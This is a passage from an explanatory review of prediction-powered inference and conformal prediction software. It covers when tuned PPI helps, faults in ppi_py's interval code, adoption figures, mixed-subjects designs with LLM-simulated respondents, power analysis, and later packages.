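In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when tuned PPI improves on the classical estimate of an average. If labels and predictions are normally distributed and unlabelled data are unlimited, tuned PPI has lower variance only when the correlation between labels and predictions is stronger than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.10 for 100 and 0.05 for 400. Predictions uncorrelated with the labels multiply the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of about 5% with 20 labels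 and 1% with 100.

So tuning can slightly reduce accuracy in small samples, contrary to the claim that it is "never worse". On the AlphaFold protein data from the PPI++ paper, where the correlation is 0.81, tuning began to reduce the error at about 10 labels.

The reported interval is a more serious concern. The code uses the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the variance, so it picks the weight that makes the estimate look most precise. Suppose the predictions are useless but happen to have a correlation of 0.3 with the labels in a sample of 20, which is not unusual. The interval will be about 5% narrower than the classical one, even though the estimate is slightly less accurate. Mani and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, this kind of variance calculation gives a narrower interval than the classical one unless the predictions vary far more in the labelled sample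 than in the population.

The problem persists even when the predictions are good. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, the tuned intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the classical intervals did. The paper's remedy is to split the labels in half, choose λ on one half, calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This removes the bias and, in the paper's tests, restored coverage to the classical level. But it needs a stronger correlation between predictions and labels to improve on the classical estimate, about 0.35 with 20 labels. `ppi_mean_ci` has no option for splitting, so an analyst with a few dozen labels would have to code it by hand or set `lam=0`. The classical interval is often the safer choice with so few labels.

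### Faults in the code

The package's source code, as shown on its documentation site in June 2026, has two faults that affect one-sided intervals. A district might want only a lower limit, to say that at least a certain share of essays pass, and would request it with `alternative="larger"`. In the earlier example, the correct 90% lower limit is 47.5%.

When `ppi_mean_ci` chooses the weight λ automatically, as it does by default, it calls itself again with that weight but leaves out the `alternative` setting. The second call therefore returns the default two-sided interval, 46.4% to 56.4%. The lower end is still a valid lower limit, but it is more conservative than the one the district requested.

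`ppboot` calculates the correct limit but returns the opposite one. With `"larger"`, the interval runs from minus infinity to the largest of the 1,000 bootstrap estimates, which would be about 61% here. With `"smaller"`, it runs from the smallest bootstrap estimate to infinity. These intervals almost always contain the true value, but they have no limit on the side where the user wanted one.

Users can avoid both faults by requesting a two-sided interval with `alpha=0.2` and reading only the end they need, which is a 90% limit.

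The `coord` setting, which is supposed to tune λ for one chosen coefficient instead of all of them together, is also unreliable. The functions for averages, logistic regression and Poisson regression accept the setting but ignore it. Linear regression uses it, but ppi_py's *API Reference for PPI* numbers the coefficients from 1, while the code numbers them from 0. A user who enters 1 for the first coefficient therefore tunes λ for the second, which can make the interval for the first wider than necessary.

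## Who took the tools up, and did they spread the methods?

The public figures for the two tools measure interest better than use. These are the dated ones, from three pages of the index Ecosyste.ms, including *aangelopoulos / conformal-prediction* and *ppi-python*:

| Tool | Date | GitHub stars | Forks | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | About March 2024 | 623 | 73 | No count |
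| Notebooks | April 2025 | 867 | 100 | No count |
| ppi_py | October 2025 | 236 | 19 | 3,502 |

A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user adds with one click, and a fork is a user's own copy of the repository. Many people star code without ever running it, or run it without starring it. The notebooks have no download count because there is no package to install. ppi_py's download count includes automated installs, so a single project that reinstalls the package 50 times a day for testing would add about 1,500 downloads a month.

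Beam, an automated tracker, showed *aangelopoulos/ppi_py* with 301 stars in May 2026. It showed the same number in October, so the figure may be out of date.

The notebooks gained 244 stars in about a year without any code changes. As of April 2025, the last recorded change was from 24 March 2024, and open issues had risen from none to four. One person had made about 130 of the 143 changes recorded by early 2024. Example code can stay useful without updates, but the software it depends on can change. NumPy, for example, removed an argument that two of the tutorial's printed samples use. ppi_py's newest release was ten months old in October 2025.

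### Mixing human and simulated subjects

The best-documented uptake is in social science, where some researchers ask a language model to answer surveys as if it were a person of a given age, sex and education. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to use such answers in place of human ones. It describes a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the simulated answers also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

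In August 2024, David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon proposed a different use for simulated answers. Their "mixed subjects design" uses PPI, treating the human answers as gold-standard labels and the model's answers as predictions. The model predicts the answers of everyone in the human sample and of a much larger group of hypothetical respondents.

Broska and his co-authors tried this on decisions in moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Under the variance formula for PPI, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the model's answers and people's. Even unlimited predictions would have only raised the effective sample size to about 11,400.

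Hullman and colleagues report gains of up to 14% from another team's use of PPI on two large social surveys, with 100 human answers as labels. They attribute the small gains partly to the models and partly to people, who often answer the same question differently on different days. No model can predict that variation. They also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's error still needs the model.

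Gains can be larger when the model labels texts or images than when it simulates survey respondents, because trained human coders tend to agree with each other more than respondents do. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman (2025) warned researchers not to expect the same gains from simulated participants as from text labelling.

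### How many labels and predictions to buy

Howes also added the design's planning method to ppi_py. He proposed the change in October 2024 in a pull request, *Power analysis* (2024). Zrnic approved it, and Angelopoulos merged it on 22 December after correcting an error in the example notebook. ppi_py's *Getting Started* guide now lists the mixed subjects paper as one of three whose methods the package implements.

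The module calculates how many labels and predictions to buy. The user supplies the cost of each and either a budget or a target effective sample size. The central function, `ppi_power`, also needs the correlation ρ between labels and predictions. Other functions estimate ρ from a pilot sample when the target is an average or a coefficient in a linear, logistic or Poisson regression.

Let γ be the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a label. When the unlabelled inputs are free, the formula in ppi_py for the cost of each unit of effective sample size, as a fraction of the cost of a label, simplifies to

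(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√γ)²

Suppose a teacher's grade costs the school district $5, a program's score costs one cent and the correlation is 0.8. The formula gives 0.40, so precision costs 60% less than it would from grades alone. The module would recommend these plans:

| Plan | Teacher grades | Essays with only a program score | Cost | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 200 | 0 | $1,000 | 200 |
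| PPI with a $1,000 budget | 189 | 5,439 | $1,001 | 495 |
| PPI with a target of 200 | 76 | 2,198 | $403 | 199 |

The last two plans miss their targets slightly because the code rounds to whole essays. If the district had only 2,000 essays, it could set that number as the limit. The module would then recommend grading 196 of them, for an effective sample size of 464.

The module recommends buying only labels when adding predictions would not save money. By the formula above, this happens when the correlation is below 2√γ/(1 + γ). That threshold is about 0.09 if a prediction costs one cent and a label costs $5, and about 0.57 if a prediction costs a tenth as much as a label. At the correlation of 0.35 from the moral dilemmas, predictions would save money only if each cost less than about 3% as much as a human answer. Even at one cent per prediction and $5 per answer, they would reduce the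 cost of a given level of precision by less than 10%.

The module can also overestimate the precision of `ppi_mean_ci`. Its calculation uses the best possible weight λ, even when that weight is above the limit of 1 in `ppi_mean_ci`. In the earlier example of a program whose scores vary too little, the calculation would include the full gain from a weight of 2, which `ppi_mean_ci` cannot use. Multiplying all the program's scores by a fixed number, such as 2.5, brings the best weight within the limit and removes the overestimate.

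Van Loon has since developed the design further with Klint Kanopka, in an R package for randomised experiments. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) describes seven ways to estimate a treatment effect, including PPI++. Three of them use the model's predictions of each person's answer both with and without the treatment. A person who scores high in one condition tends to score high in the other, so the difference between the two predictions varies less than if they were unrelated. The package also includes sample splitting, which `ppi_mean_ci` lacks.

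In van Loon and Kanopka's worked example, a researcher has $5,000, which would buy answers from 1,000 people at $5 each. Predictions cost one cent each. PPI++ with 960 people and 20,000 simulated respondents matches the precision of about 1,840 people, and the best of the seven methods matches about 1,900. But van Loon and Kanopka made the predictions by adding noise to the true answers, so the two correlate at about 0.77 with treatment and 0.64 without. The model in the moral-dilemma study predicted people's answers much less well.

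### Studies that build on PPI

Other researchers have adapted PPI from the papers, which is different from running ppi_py. *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024) studies verbal autopsies, interviews with a relative or caregiver used to work out why someone died. Health agencies rely on them where most deaths happen outside hospitals. The PPI++ paper mentions that the method could handle outcomes with several categories but doesn't give the details, so Fan and colleagues derived a version for five broad causes of death.

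They tested it on data from six sites in four countries where the true causes of death were known. For the site in Uttar Pradesh, India, they trained text classifiers on the other five sites and prompted GPT-4 without examples. They then kept 20% of the site's true causes, replaced the rest with predictions, and estimated how cause of death varied with age.

Treating the predictions as true gave badly wrong coefficients for two of the simpler classifiers. The corrected estimates were close to those from the full set of true causes, whichever model made the predictions. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 75%, but it cost $3,000 to run, while the simple classifiers cost almost nothing. Even before correction, one simple classifier with 63% accuracy gave coefficients about as close to the truth as GPT-4's. Fan and colleagues concluded that the best model for predicting individual causes of death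 may not be the best for estimating a population pattern.

PPI also suits the evaluation of AI models, where human ratings are expensive and a second model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the test questions into groups and apply PPI within each. This helps when the automatic grader is more reliable on some kinds of question than on others. If it agreed with people closely about arithmetic but poorly about poetry, a single weight λ would be too low for arithmetic and too high for poetry.

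These two papers show that PPI has spread as a method. They are weaker evidence that people use the package, since researchers extending the method have to write new code anyway.

### Later software for PPI

The R package ipd lets users compare PPI with other methods. *Inference on Predicted Data* (Salerno, Miao and colleagues, 2026) documents a single function that runs eight methods, including PPI, PPI++ and an earlier correction from 2020. Users switch between them by changing one argument. ipd defaults to a 95% interval and ppi_py to a different level, so the same analysis will give intervals of different widths unless the user sets the levels to match.

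The ipd manual credits the PPI papers for the methods. Some of the code also appears to come from ppi_py. Several helper functions, such as `ols_get_stats` and `logistic_get_stats`, have the same names in both packages, apart from a leading underscore in Python. The descriptions of their inputs are nearly identical, and one in ipd refers to `None`, Python's word for an empty value, instead of R's `NULL`.

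The R package pppower is for planning studies in which the number of unlabelled examples is already fixed, such as when a hospital has a set number of scans and needs to know how many a doctor must read. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* contrasts this with the approach of Broska and his co-authors, who choose the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples together. Suppose the district has 10,000 essays scored by the program and wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from last year's 50% pass rate, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 785 teacher grades without the program, but about 300 if the program's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the teachers' grades.

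pppower also accepts the figures that developers usually publish for a classifier, such as the share of true cases it detects, so the user does not have to calculate a correlation. It has an online calculator as well.

The Python package ppi_aipw adjusts the predictions before using them. Suppose essays that the program rates at 0.8 pass only 60% of the time, while its ratings near 0 and 1 are accurate. A single weight λ shrinks all the ratings in proportion, so it cannot fix an error that affects only the middle of the scale. The package's paper, *Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference*, describes fitting a smooth curve that maps the ratings to the outcomes in the labelled data. This can narrow the confidence interval without retraining the model.

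The same page cites Angelopoulos's papers but places PPI and PPI++ within augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), a framework for missing data that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published in 1994. Statisticians who knew that literature already had most of the theory, though not under the name PPI or with modern AI predictions in mind.

None of the R packages needs ppi_py to run, so its download count leaves out people who use PPI through them.

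### Software for conformal prediction

ConformalPrediction.jl is a package for the programming language Julia. Its developer "read and re-read" the *Gentle Introduction* tutorial and a paper by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues while building it. In the documentation, the developer also thanks Angelopoulos, among others, for joining discussions of the package. One of the package's tests, which checks coverage among cases with similar-sized prediction sets, comes from the tutorial. In the documentation's example, overall coverage is 94.7%, but coverage in the worst size group is 90.4%.

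The package goes beyond the notebooks' main method by including Barber and colleagues' jackknife+, which trains the model repeatedly, leaving out one example each time. This avoids setting data aside for calibration but takes much more computing. A user can wrap an existing Julia model in one line.

Python users have several libraries to choose from. MAPIE, which the Julia documentation recommends, first came out in 2021, before the notebooks. PUNCC comes from a French research programme on trustworthy AI, and TorchCP is for models built with the deep-learning library PyTorch. Henrik Boström's crepes can produce a whole probability distribution for a numerical answer, using a method from Vovk's line of research.

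### How much of the spread is due to the code

Conformal prediction had a following long before 2021. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published a book about it in 2005. In the early 2010s Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for a statistical audience, and a 2018 paper from that group came with an R package. So Angelopoulos and Bates were not the first to introduce the method to researchers or to release code for it.

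The tutorial and its notebooks made conformal prediction easier to learn, because they suit readers with little statistical training. Angelopoulos and Bates also made video lectures, and Angelopoulos helped organise workshops on it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The Julia package is good evidence that the tutorial reached people who then built software, though its developer credits the paper and conversations with Angelopoulos, not the notebooks.

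The notebooks may have mattered more to people who leave no record, such as an engineer who copied twenty lines into a company's program. The star count is consistent with this, but readers of the popular tutorial may also have bookmarked the code and never opened it. The order of events doesn't settle the question either, because the tutorial came out five months before the repository and prints enough code for a reader to use conformal prediction without the notebooks.

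The evidence that the code itself mattered is better for PPI, because Howes built directly on ppi_py and ipd shares some helper functions with it. But people could also learn about PPI without the code. The first PPI paper appeared in *Science*, which reaches researchers across fields, and by 2026 outsiders such as Song and colleagues were writing their own practical guides to the method.
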